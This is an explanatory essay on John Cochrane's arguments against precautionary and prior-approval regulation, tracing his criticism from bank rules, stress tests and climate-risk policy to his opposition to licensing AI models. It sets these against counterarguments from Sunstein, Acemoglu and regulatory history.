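# John Cochrane on precautionary regulation, from banking and climate risk to AI

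## The precautionary principle and the alternatives to it

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, opposes requiring AI developers to get government approval before releasing a model. He thinks nobody can foresee how a new technology will affect an economy or a society, and that officials should write rules for AI only after experience has shown what harm it does. Parts of this reasoning come from his earlier criticism of American bank regulation and of plans to have financial regulators police climate risk.

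Cochrane's field is finance and monetary economics. His *Biographical Sketch* (2025) lists a physics degree from MIT, a doctorate in economics from Berkeley, posts at the University of Chicago, the presidency of the American Finance Association, and the books *Asset Pricing* and *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level*. He is an adjunct scholar of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and blogs as "the Grumpy Economist". He races gliders, which explains why he refers to aviation so often in his arguments.

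The earliest relevant text is *The Rule of Law in the Regulatory State* (2015), which Cochrane wrote for a Hoover conference on Magna Carta. It criticizes the discretion of federal agencies, meaning officials' freedom to decide cases without a clear rule known in advance. In 2021 Cochrane wrote several pieces on climate and finance. These were testimony to the Senate banking committee and an article in *City Journal* in March, the essay *Climate risk to the financial system* in July, and two articles for *National Review Online*, *Climate Economics* in September and *A Convenient Myth* in November. These 2021 pieces do not discuss AI, which he took up in September 2024 in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", one of twelve essays in *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford collection modeled on the Federalist Papers. In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers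 released *We Must Act Now*, a call to prepare for AI's economic effects, and Cochrane responded to it in a Cato podcast with the economist Ryan Bourne (Bourne and Cochrane 2026).

### Weak and strong precaution

In the podcast, Cochrane says he fears "a preemptive permissions regime". He does not use the older name for the thinking behind such regimes, the precautionary principle, which holds that a possible serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proven it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), traces the principle to German environmental policy of the 1970s and reports that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. The versions differ, and in another essay, *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein counts at least twenty incompatible definitions and ranks them from weak to strong.

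Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development, is the standard weak version of the precautionary principle. If the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, a government may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out little more than that one excuse, and a government may still decline to act because the damage would be small or reversible, or because the remedy costs too much. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to this weak version.

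A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and environmental activists set out the strong version in 1998 at Wingspread, in Racine, Wisconsin. They declared that precautionary measures should follow whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, without Rio's conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective. They also put the burden of proof, which Rio assigns to no one, on whoever proposes the activity and not on the public. Rio thus allows a government to act on thin evidence, while Wingspread requires the innovator to stop until the evidence improves.

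American law has borrowed from precautionary thinking without adopting the name. The Clean Air Act, for instance, requires regulators to set air standards with "an adequate margin of safety". But in 2002 John Graham said that the US government recognized no universal precautionary principle and considered it mythical, "like a unicorn".

### Why Sunstein calls the strong form incoherent

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no direction, because every available course, including inaction, carries some risk to health or the environment, and the principle therefore forbids them all. This objection is more basic than the usual complaint that the principle stifles innovation.

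Suppose a small firm has built a robot that climbs the outside of tall buildings and washes the windows. People on ropes do this work now, and ten of them fall to their deaths each year nationwide. The robot could do half of this work, but it might also lose its grip and fall on someone. The firm's engineers expect one such death a year across the country, but would not be surprised by three.

Under the Wingspread rule, the firm must show that the robot is safe. It can't, so the robot is banned. But the ban is also an activity that threatens human health, because five people a year die on ropes who would otherwise have lived, and its proponents can't prove it harmless either. The principle therefore rules out both the ban and the robot. A compromise, such as allowing robots only on low buildings, fails for the same reason.

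Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. He points to loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), a belief that nature is benign, and the ease with which vivid accidents come to mind. A robot falling on a pedestrian is more likely to make the evening news than the tenth rope accident of the year. Sunstein says people also neglect how improbable a bad outcome is and what side effects regulation has.

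This is a good argument, but it works only against a precautionary principle applied to every risk at once. A legislature can put the burden of proof on the makers of a listed class of products, as the United States does with new drugs, without causing paralysis. It should then give the public a reason for the list, which the precautionary principle cannot supply. Sunstein also concedes that a low risk may justify regulation, compares precaution to a kind of insurance, and cites a collection of case studies in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos.

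Cost-benefit analysis is the main alternative to the precautionary principle. The analyst lists the effects of each course of action, multiplies each by its probability, converts them to a common unit where possible, and compares the totals. For the robot, the analyst weighs five deaths avoided against one expected death, or three in the bad case, and also counts the price of the machines and the wages saved. These numbers favor using the robot. However, they leave out the fact that window cleaners accept their risk for pay, while pedestrians have not agreed to theirs. Economists class such harm to people outside a transaction as a market failure, a specific reason why free exchange gives a bad result, and it is a standard reason to regulate.

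Cochrane favors cost-benefit analysis over the precautionary principle. In his Senate testimony he called for climate policy "with explicit cost-benefit analysis", and in *Climate Economics* he favored the same method together with carbon taxes. So when he objected to climate-risk rules for banks, he was not arguing that governments should ignore the climate.

Cost-benefit analysis has a weakness, though, where the case for precaution is strongest. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studied catastrophes for which prior knowledge doesn't bound the overall damage tightly enough. He showed that uncertainty about how the underlying system works leaves a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes keep more probability than they would under a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, even after the analyst has learned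 from the data. Suppose a loss of 1 has probability 1/2, a loss of 2 has probability 1/4, a loss of 4 has probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible loss adds 1/2 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. An analyst can get a finite answer by choosing where to stop counting, but the answer then depends mostly on that choice. This problem arises for hazards that might have no ceiling, but not for ones like falling robots.

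### Four ways to govern one robot

After a government has weighed the costs and benefits, it still has to choose a legal arrangement. There are at least four, and they differ in who decides, when they decide, what evidence they use, and who pays for a mistake.

Under **prior approval**, an activity is illegal until an official permits it. An agency examines the robot before the first sale, using tests the firm has run at its own expense. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines in roughly this way. Samuel Issacharoff, in *Regulating after the Fact* (2007), explains that American law makes an exception for medicines because a company's fear for its reputation is too weak a safeguard when a contaminated product could injure vast numbers of people.

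If the agency approves a bad robot, pedestrians get hurt. If it refuses or delays a good one, the firm loses money and window cleaners keep falling, though no one can say which of them the robot would have saved. The second kind of mistake can last a long time. Cochrane's 2015 essay retells the story of a salmon genetically engineered to mature about 40 percent faster. Its developer applied to the FDA in 1996. By 2012 the FDA had concluded that the fish was as safe to eat as ordinary Atlantic salmon, but the application was still pending when Cochrane wrote.

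Issacharoff also cites a study of 85 countries by Simeon Djankov and colleagues, who found that countries with heavier regulation of entry into business had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better goods. This is a correlation, and it concerns permits to open a firm, so it is weaker evidence about permits for dangerous products.

A milder form of approval lets companies go ahead if the regulator does not respond in time. American merger law does this for certain companies, which must first notify the Federal Trade Commission and wait. Cochrane proposed a similar rule for regulators in general, with automatic approval after about six months without a response.

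Under a **published rule book**, officials also act before any harm, but they set rules for robots in general instead of deciding on this particular one. The rules might require a second cable that can hold five times the machine's weight, and forbid work in high winds. The firm fits the cable and starts selling without asking for approval. An inspector may check later and fine the firm if the cable is missing.

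The evidence is whatever regulators knew when they wrote the rules, which may be little for a new machine. If the cable they required is useless, every firm still pays for it, and pedestrians are exposed to any hazard the regulators overlooked.

Both of these arrangements are ex ante regulation, meaning rules or approvals that apply before an activity causes harm. Cochrane distinguishes between them and does not oppose all ex ante regulation. In 2015 he listed "rule book" versus "permission" as one of his tests of whether regulation respects the rule of law, by which he means limits on state power such as knowable rules, open evidence and appeal to an independent court. With a rule book, he wrote, "If you follow the rule book, you're ok." His example of regulation by permission was environmental review, where the applicant needs approval and the official has wide latitude in giving it.

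Cochrane, a pilot, complains about the Federal Aviation Administration but credits it with a culture in which the plain text of a rule counts and each pilot is expected to know it. The agency is a less pure example than he suggests, because it must certify a new airliner's design before the plane carries passengers. In his July 2021 essay, he also wanted regulators to raise "dramatically" the financial system's equity capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses without causing default. A capital requirement is a strict ex ante rule, since it binds a bank long before the bank fails.

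Cochrane objects to firms having to ask the regulator before they act. A rule book can have the same effect if it grows so long and vague that a firm must ask the regulator what it means.

**Liability** is the legal duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm one has caused. The firm sells its robot without prior approval or a special rule. If a robot falls on a pedestrian, the pedestrian or the family sues, and a judge or jury decides the case with the wreckage, the maintenance log and the firm's internal emails in evidence. The court has far better information about that accident than any agency could have had beforehand, but gets it only after someone has been hurt.

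The prospect of paying damages is meant to make the firm careful from the start. Suppose a second cable costs $200 and cuts the chance of a $1 million accident by one in 2,000. The cable saves the firm $500 in expected damages, so the firm installs it without being told to. Issacharoff says this works only if victims can get the relevant information and take it to an effective court. If either condition fails, or if the firm cannot pay, the victims bear the loss.

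Private suits can be very effective where the conditions hold. Issacharoff's main example is the securities market, where no federal agency approves share offerings on their merits. He cites Howell Jackson's finding that private class actions recovered twice as much for alleged fraud victims in 2000–2002 as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department did. However, those victims had lost money, which compensation can replace. A country can also combine liability with regulatory approval, as the United States does for drug makers.

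**Waiting for experience.** The government writes no robot rules for now. Firms and building owners decide whether to use the machines, and some years later officials write rules based on the record of accidents and near misses. Of the four arrangements, this one gives officials the best evidence, but people get hurt in the meantime. A Gizmodo article on airline safety gives the example of pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear. The industry learned to install warning systems only after accidents, which the article calls "a heavy price to pay". Ordinary liability can still apply throughout the wait. Issacharoff insists on this difference between a market with no regulation and one that firms can enter easily but must answer for their conduct in afterwards.

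Cochrane recommends waiting before regulating AI. "There has always been time to learn," he wrote in the 2024 essay, in a passage reproduced in Chand Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*. In his account, regulation comes "where necessary", once people have a concrete understanding of the problems. Sooran turns this into a law that a new technology should not be regulated until experience is sufficient to understand its "full impact". That is stricter than what Cochrane wrote, because people may understand one problem early, while a technology's full impact may take a century to see and they may never agree on it.

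The essays also give little reason to think that Cochrane wants lawsuits to fill the gap. In the 2015 essay, he complains about prosecutions under rules that nobody could have known beforehand, such as those for insider trading. In the conclusion of the 2024 essay, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, he calls for "a government of rights, not of permissions." He relies there on competition, civil society, the media and academia, along with regulatory agencies, to find and fix problems as they occur, and doesn't mention suing for damages.

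## What Cochrane concluded from Dodd-Frank and climate-risk rules

In 2015 Cochrane agreed with the common complaint that American regulation was expensive, but he worried more that officials with enough discretion could make people afraid to oppose them. He thought "get rid of regulations" was too simple an answer, much like "get rid of laws", and proposed eleven tests of whether a regulation respects the rule of law.

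The central test is whether a regulation works as a rule or as an excuse for officials to impose their will. A requirement to build at least six feet from the property line is a rule, even if it is silly, but a ban on "abusive practices" lets officials decide what counts as abuse. Making a regulation longer doesn't fix this, because officials can find support for almost any decision in thousands of pages of vague and contradictory text, and firms end up asking for permission anyway.

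Another test is whether a firm could have known the rule before it acted. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department accused the car lender Ally of charging minority borrowers more, and Ally paid nearly $100 million to settle. Car lenders may not collect data on a borrower's race, so the officials inferred it from surnames and zip codes. Ally surely knew that discrimination was illegal, but Cochrane objected that it could not have known which statistical method the government would use, and so could not check its own loans.

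Cochrane took two more tests from the courts, where the accused can see the evidence and appeal to someone other than the accuser. A company in a dispute with an agency often can't see how the agency reached its decision, and may have to appeal to the same agency. His other tests include whether an ordinary person can understand the rule without hiring a former official, and whether enforcement is routine or rare and ruinous.

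All of these tests concern procedure. A harmful rule could pass all eleven, and a sensible decision could fail most of them.

### MetLife and the stress tests

Cochrane's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2,300-page law that Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that can declare a company "systemic" and so put it under the Federal Reserve's supervision even if it is not a bank. Cochrane objected that the act never defines "systemic", which he thought made the label nearly impossible to fight. The act does list factors for the council to weigh, such as a company's borrowing, but it also lets the council consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate.

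In December 2014 the council applied the label to MetLife, a large insurer, and MetLife sued. Cochrane relied on *Wall Street Journal* reports that officials would not say exactly which threats made MetLife a systemic risk, or what it could change to stop being one. MetLife also complained that the council had acted as legislator, investigator, prosecutor and judge. Cochrane took no position on these charges because the case was still open, but he called it a "miracle" that the company had dared to sue.

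MetLife won in March 2016, when Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington threw out the designation. She found that the council had ignored its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, and had refused to consider what the designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018. The ruling supports Cochrane's complaint that the council had not justified its decision, but it shows that a company could fight the designation.

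Cochrane put some of the blame on the Chevron doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. This removes one of the obstacles he described. However, MetLife won its case while Chevron was still in force, largely because the council had reasoned badly. Congress can still explicitly grant an agency discretion by telling it to do what is "appropriate". Overruling Chevron also does not give companies a right to see the evidence against them.

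Cochrane's other example from Dodd-Frank was the stress test, in which Federal Reserve staff invent a severe recession and use computer models to estimate how much capital each bank would have left. He thought the first test, in spring 2009, was a success. But the staff made up new scenarios each time and did not announce them in advance, so banks could not know what to prepare for. Cochrane feared that the Fed might one day design a scenario to hurt a bank that had "stepped out of line". He had no example of this happening, and described the staff he had talked to as honest and apolitical.

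The Fed kept the scenario secret because banks that know it will arrange to pass, a reason Cochrane also gave. Suppose the Fed announces that next year's imagined recession includes a crash in office buildings but not in farmland. A bank can then sell its office loans, buy farm loans, and do better on the test without being any safer, so the Fed learns less from the result.

Bank trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024. The Fed then proposed in the Federal Register (2025) to publish full documentation of its stress-test models every year and to invite comment on the scenarios. The board adopted the reforms 6–1 on September 30, 2026, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects this to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much change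 in their overall level, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

Governor Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) had frozen the banks' stress-related capital requirements until 2027 so it could first consider public comments on its models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called the frozen levels "outdated" and argued that public comment would make the tests stagnate. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, another Fed official conceded that early publication could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets.

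In the June 2026 stress test, the banks' capital fell by less than in any year since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020, as Campbell reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). Nobody can tell from the headline result whether the banks became safer, the test became easier, or the banks got better at preparing for it.

### Why firms might stop criticizing their regulators

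In 2015 Cochrane wrote that each big bank had dozens to hundreds of regulators working inside it, who had to approve every major decision. An executive who will soon need an agency's approval has little to gain from criticizing it, so officials don't have to threaten anyone. Cochrane thought large firms were accepting a bargain in which they gave the regulator and the administration political support in return for protection from competitors.

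Cochrane's best evidence that regulators protect companies from competition comes from California's health-insurance exchange. UnitedHealth stayed out the first year and then asked to join. The exchange's director said that established insurers should not be free to come in right away and undercut the companies that had taken part from the start. Cochrane noted that the director said nothing about whether UnitedHealth could serve its customers.

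This differs from regulatory capture, in which established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Cochrane thinks officials have more power than the firms, the reverse of the capture theory that the Chicago economist George Stigler made famous. In *Law and the Regulatory State*, a later version of the argument, he wrote, "Capture is now going the other way." After the Federal Communications Commission canceled an $885 million award to Elon Musk's satellite company Starlink, Cochrane (2023) suggested in *Time for a new (?) theory of regulation* that regulators were using their power over companies to demand political support.

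The question mark in that title was warranted, because readers of the post pointed out that Fred McChesney had published a similar theory of "rent extraction" in 1987. Another reader noted that the commission had explained its decision by saying that Starlink's performance was moving away from the required standard. Cochrane had relied on the dissent of one commissioner, Brendan Carr.

A claim about silence is hard to test because a quiet firm may be frightened or simply content. Cochrane's most suggestive case was Standard & Poor's, which downgraded American government debt and later settled for about $1.4 billion over its ratings of mortgage securities. Its rival Moody's had given the same ratings and had paid nothing when he wrote. But in January 2017, while the same administration was still in office, Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million.

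Industries have often fought their regulators in public, too. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that industries invariably resisted "social regulation", the kind that applies across many industries. Peltzman thinks this resistance is a problem for the theory of capture, and it is also a problem for Cochrane's theory. The banks' suit over stress tests fits either view, because they challenged the Fed but did so through trade groups, which spared any one bank from standing out.

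William Black, a former savings-and-loan regulator, objected to Cochrane's choice of officials as examples of abuse. Cochrane had cited Lois Lerner, a tax official under President Obama whose office delayed applications from conservative groups. Black (2017), in *John Cochrane Loves the Rule of Law (Some Exceptions Apply)*, replied that the Justice Department had repeatedly found no basis for prosecuting her. He listed abuses by Republican officials that Cochrane had left out, including a traffic jam that New Jersey Governor Chris Christie's aides created to punish a critic. Above all, he asked why Cochrane was silent about President Trump, who had suggested revoking the licenses of critical media.

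Black is right that Cochrane's examples are one-sided, which makes Cochrane a poor guide to which party abuses its power more, but this doesn't refute the idea that discretion invites abuse. Black agrees that using the government against political opponents is "obscene", and his own examples help show that it happens. By 2021 Cochrane was also using Trump as an example.

### The climate argument of 2021

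In 2021 the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission were preparing to treat climate change as a threat to financial stability. Cochrane disputed that climate change could bring down the financial system, though he did not question climate science. His argument starts from definitions.

Cochrane defines climate as the range of possible weather and how likely each kind is, and risk as something people do not expect. A risk to the financial system means losses so large and sudden that they use up banks' equity and long-term debt and start a run, in which short-term lenders all demand their money at once. An investor losing money on oil shares is not a risk to the system. A climate risk to the financial system would therefore have to be a sudden, unexpected and very large change in the range of weather.

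It would also have to happen soon. Regulators can judge banks' current loans over about five years, or ten at most. In *City Journal*, Cochrane pointed out that banks failed in 2008 over mortgage investments from 2006, and that any trouble in 2100 will come from investments made in 2095. He argued that everyone knows where the climate is going over the next five years. When he carelessly made this claim about the weather at the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *21st Century Economy* (2022), Senator Jon Tester, a Montana farmer, answered that he didn't know what the weather on his farm would be in four or five days.

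Cochrane then compared weather-related damage, which fell from 0.26 percent of world GDP in 1990 to 0.18 percent in 2020, with the 10 percent fall in GDP during the COVID recession. Unexpected climate damage would have to be about 50 times larger to do as much harm. This comparison is rough, partly because 10 percent is about how far American output fell in the first half of 2020. World GDP fell only about 3 percent over the whole year, which reduces the multiple to about 17. Destroyed buildings also differ from lost output. But even a 17-fold increase is a lot to expect within five years.

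Advocates of climate-risk rules also worry about "transition risk", the chance that new laws or technologies make fossil-fuel companies worthless. Cochrane replied that financial crises come from short-term debt, and that these companies have little of it. Exxon had $157 billion in shares and $51 billion in long-term debt, but only $19 billion in short-term debt. He added that declining industries have never caused a crash, and that the crash of 1929 hit radio and cars rather than horse-drawn carriages.

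Cochrane concluded that the regulators' stated reason was a pretext. Congress would not pass the climate policy, and the law lets regulators act only on financial risks, so they had relabeled the policy as financial regulation. He asked readers to imagine Trump returning to office and ordering banks to freeze the accounts of customers who couldn't prove their legal status. Regulators who had stretched their mandate for the climate would find it hard to refuse.

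There is some evidence for this charge. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called the council's 2021 climate report a "critical first step forward in addressing the threat of climate change", which is not a financial goal. At the Senate hearing, Marilyn Waite of the Hewlett Foundation described finance as an essential part of solving climate change. But other advocates sincerely believed that banks were in danger, and Cochrane's phrase "Big Lie" implies deliberate deception.

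Gregory Gelzinis, of the Center for American Progress, told the senators that the possible size of the danger "demands regulators employ a precautionary principle". Cochrane did not use the term in his testimony. Gelzinis also argued that regulators would break the law if they ignored climate risk, because Congress had told them to keep banks sound and the financial system stable.

Gelzinis also described how the damage could spread within Cochrane's five years. A bank may make a thirty-year loan on a house near the coast and rely on the owner's insurance, but the insurer renews the policy only one year at a time. If the insurer leaves the area, the bank suddenly holds a risk it thought it had passed on. Gelzinis said that insurers had lost an average of over $100 billion a year in the past five years, compared with less than $50 billion going back forty years. This is compatible with Cochrane's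 figures, because the world economy also grew. The insurance problem could ruin a bank that lends mostly in one coastal region, but it would have to hit many regions at once to threaten the whole system.

The economists Karl Schmedders and Rick van der Ploeg (2021) questioned the five-year limit. They argued that climate change, unlike the 2008 crisis, will have irreversible outcomes, and that its scale should make regulators reconsider how far ahead they look. Cochrane had said that regulation cannot protect banks against tipping points nobody has modeled, and they answered that climate economists do model tipping points. They also thought that climate-related financial rules could make officials more accountable for their decisions.

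Irreversible damage is a good reason to cut emissions early, but it doesn't follow that bank regulators should do it. Cochrane had argued in a postscript to his July essay that even if a climate disaster could sink the banks within ten years, no restriction on lending to oil companies would prevent it, because temperatures respond too slowly. The government would have to build dikes and clear brush instead.

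Chenet, Ryan-Collins and van Lerven (2021) argued for a "precautionary approach to financial policy" in *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty*. Demekas and Grippa (2024), in *‘Tis new to thee’*, were still disputing colleagues' view that climate risk was a clear and present danger to financial stability.

American regulators have since dropped most of the program. The Fed left an international network of central banks working on climate in January 2025, and in October it and the other federal bank regulators withdrew their climate-risk principles for large banks. Cochrane correctly predicted that the policy would not last without support from both parties, but his warning that the rules, once written, would be "immune to the whims of pesky voters" proved wrong. Neither outcome shows whether the risk was real, since a new administration can also drop a good policy.

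### Equity capital instead of forecasts

Cochrane admitted that some terrible climate event might cause a run within ten years, though nothing in current science described one. He was much more worried about wars, cyberattacks and worse pandemics. Years of stress tests had not prepared regulators for COVID, and he didn't expect them to foresee the next shock either. He wanted to make banks fund themselves with much more equity capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause.

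Suppose two banks each have $100 in assets. The first has $5 of equity and owes $95 to depositors and other lenders. The second has $30 of equity and owes $70. Then each loses 10 percent of its assets, leaving each with $90. The first bank still owes $95, so its equity is gone and its lenders are short by $5. Any depositor who suspects this has a reason to withdraw before the others do. The second bank owes $70 and has $20 of equity left. Its owners have lost a third of their money, but it can still repay its lenders in full, so they have no reason to run.

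No official had to predict whether the loss would come from a hurricane, a war or bad mortgages. More equity lets a bank survive a larger loss, but it doesn't remove the danger, since both banks would fail after a loss of 35 percent.

A capital requirement is still an ex ante rule, and it applies even to banks that would never have failed. But it does well on Cochrane's tests, because a bank knows how much capital it needs and, once it complies, can lend to whomever it likes without asking permission. Officials still have to choose the required level, and bankers object that a high one makes loans more expensive because shareholders demand a higher return than depositors. Supporters reply that shareholders will accept a lower return from a safer bank.

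Cochrane has not been entirely consistent about this. At the hearing, he agreed that the largest banks should have much higher capital requirements, "for all risks, not just climate". The committee's chairman, Sherrod Brown, then asked whether the Fed should extend a pandemic exemption that had loosened one such requirement, the supplementary leverage ratio. Cochrane also said yes to this, "because leverage is not capital". That answer is puzzling because the ratio sets the minimum capital a bank must hold against its total assets.

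Three of the four largest bank failures in American history happened in spring 2023, at Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. Cochrane had written in 2021 that the next crisis would come from something other than the climate, and this one came from rising interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds when rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. By the end of 2022 it had about $16 billion of equity and about the same amount of unrealized losses on its bonds. In March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. If its equity had been 30 percent of its assets, the bank would have had over $60 billion to cover the losses on its bonds.

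The Fed had not tested for this. Its severe scenario for 2022 assumed short-term interest rates would stay near zero, and Silicon Valley Bank had not yet been through a stress test anyway. But the shock was foreseeable. Barr, who led the Fed's own review, found that supervisors had seen weaknesses at the bank and had been too slow to make it fix them. He also blamed the looser rules the Fed had adopted for banks of that size after Congress amended Dodd-Frank in 2018. The first finding fits Cochrane's distrust of discretion, while the second suggests that stricter ordinary rules would have helped.

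Silicon Valley Bank's failure also shows how discretion can return to a simple capital rule, since any equity requirement depends on someone deciding what a bank's assets are worth. Accounting standards let the bank value most of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them, so its reported equity looked healthy until it had to sell.

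## Cochrane's case against approving AI in advance

More bank equity helps even in a crisis that no official predicted. In "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", Cochrane argued that officials can't predict what AI will do either, and that a regulator who tries to approve it in advance will do more harm than good. In the July 2026 podcast, Bourne told him that at least two signatories of *We Must Act Now* wanted developers to convince a regulator that a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, was safe before releasing it. Cochrane made the same argument in reply.

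### Can anyone foresee what AI will do?

In a passage that Sooran reproduces, Cochrane says that nobody speculating about a new technology, from movable type to Twitter, has ever foreseen its effects on society. Many effects remain disputed even in hindsight, and historians still disagree about whether the industrial revolution helped democracy. In the 1970s, Breyer, a future Supreme Court justice, and the economist Zeckhauser had a similar worry about genetic engineering. They compared predicting its effects to asking a Victorian about the social consequences of the automobile.

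This argument is convincing about democracy, but a safety rule requires foreseeing only one hazard, which people sometimes do. Alexander Fleming correctly warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that patients who took too little penicillin would breed resistant bacteria.

Cochrane's main target was Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize later in 2024. In an April 2024 column in Diplomatic Courier, Acemoglu wrote that disrupting a complex society has unforeseen consequences, and gave the example of Facebook, which never set out to poison public debate. He concluded that the public should not leave its institutions to tech entrepreneurs. Cochrane accepted this premise but concluded that a government can't do anything useful in advance about consequences it can't foresee. He also asked whom Acemoglu meant by "we" in the column.

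Acemoglu's position doesn't require officials to foresee anything, though. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modeled an economy in which each industry can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but might be disastrous. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is disastrous, but each year without a disaster makes that less likely.

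Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is capable of causing a disaster, and that if it is, the disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of a disaster this year is then 2 percent. If one happens, an industry that has adopted AI has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with it, so its chance of getting stuck this year is 1 percent. If AI would add $10 million to the industry's output this year, adopting it now is worthwhile only if getting stuck would cost less than $1 billion. After ten years without a disaster, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent, and the limit rises to about $2.5 billion. The safest industries should therefore adopt AI first and the most dangerous ones later.

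Acemoglu and Lensman also found that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the damage is large and grows with its abilities. They recommend taxes that differ by industry or, if those aren't feasible, a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses. Their case for caution depends on harm being hard to undo, because there would be no reason to wait if every industry could switch back at once.

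### What delay costs

Regulation can also keep people in what the lawyer Peter Huber called a "hazardous present" by blocking something safer. Cochrane gives several historical examples, which vary a lot in quality.

The Chinese treasure fleet is the weakest of Cochrane's examples. He says that fifteenth-century emperors had ships far larger than any in Europe, but banned ocean voyages in 1430 because they feared the merchants' power. He told Bourne that they burned the ships and the plans, and that this is why the two of them speak English and not Chinese. But the last great voyage set out in 1431 and returned in 1433. The fleet was a government project that carried envoys and tribute, and officials objected to its cost while the Mongols threatened the northern border. The story about an official destroying the records concerns events decades later, and historians doubt it. The Ming ban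 on private sea trade would have been a better example, but it began in 1371, before the voyages.

Cochrane is mostly right that Europe rejected genetically modified crops without evidence that they were unsafe to eat. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and most member countries still don't allow farmers to grow them. But Spanish farmers grow modified maize, and Europe imports millions of tons of modified soy for animal feed. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that these foods were less safe than other foods.

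Cochrane is wrong to say vitamin-A rice "has saved the eyesight of millions", because farmers have barely grown it. The Philippines approved it for commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Some children probably did lose their sight because of opposition and regulation, but these weren't the only causes of the delay. The first version, announced in 2000, contained too little of the vitamin's precursor to help much.

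Nuclear power is Cochrane's best example. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year. But Cochrane overstates the role of regulators in the decline of American nuclear power. Electricity demand grew more slowly than expected after 1973 and interest rates rose, so utilities canceled many coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

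He also says the Bush administration banned research on new embryonic stem cell lines in 2001, but the administration only denied that research federal funding. Private and state funding continued.

Cochrane chose cases in which caution did harm, but the history of drug approval also includes harm from too little caution. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under a 1938 law, it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA knew of only 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

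Kelsey had not predicted this, and some of her early questions were about nerve damage. But she kept the drug off the market long enough for other countries to discover the harm. The 60-day rule resembles Cochrane's proposal for automatic approval when a regulator doesn't respond in time, and it protected Americans only because Kelsey kept responding.

In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs afterwards fell from roughly 40 a year to 16. He estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Regulation probably wasn't the only cause, because drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the decline there was smaller. Peltzman's finding doesn't count against the safety check that stopped thalidomide, since he studied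 the stricter law that followed.

### Learning from accidents

Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for the Boeing 737 without stopping air travel from developing, and the answer is surely no. Congress didn't require federal certification of aircraft until 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and it acted partly because the industry wanted passengers to trust airplanes.

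But Boeing could not put the 737 into service until the Federal Aviation Administration certified the design in December 1967. The history of aviation therefore supports learning before writing rules, but it gives little support to opposing prior approval once the rules exist, or to relying on liability alone. Approval can also fail, as it did with the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

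*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, recommends leaving new technologies to general laws that judges adapt case by case. This is close to Cochrane's position but relies more on courts. The United States tried something similar with the steam engine, a technology Cochrane is glad no policymaker steered. Steamboat boilers kept exploding, and in 1838 Congress introduced weak inspections and made a burst boiler evidence of the owner's negligence. Explosions continued to kill hundreds of people. In 1852 Congress required pressure tests and licensed engineers, and deaths from explosions fell.

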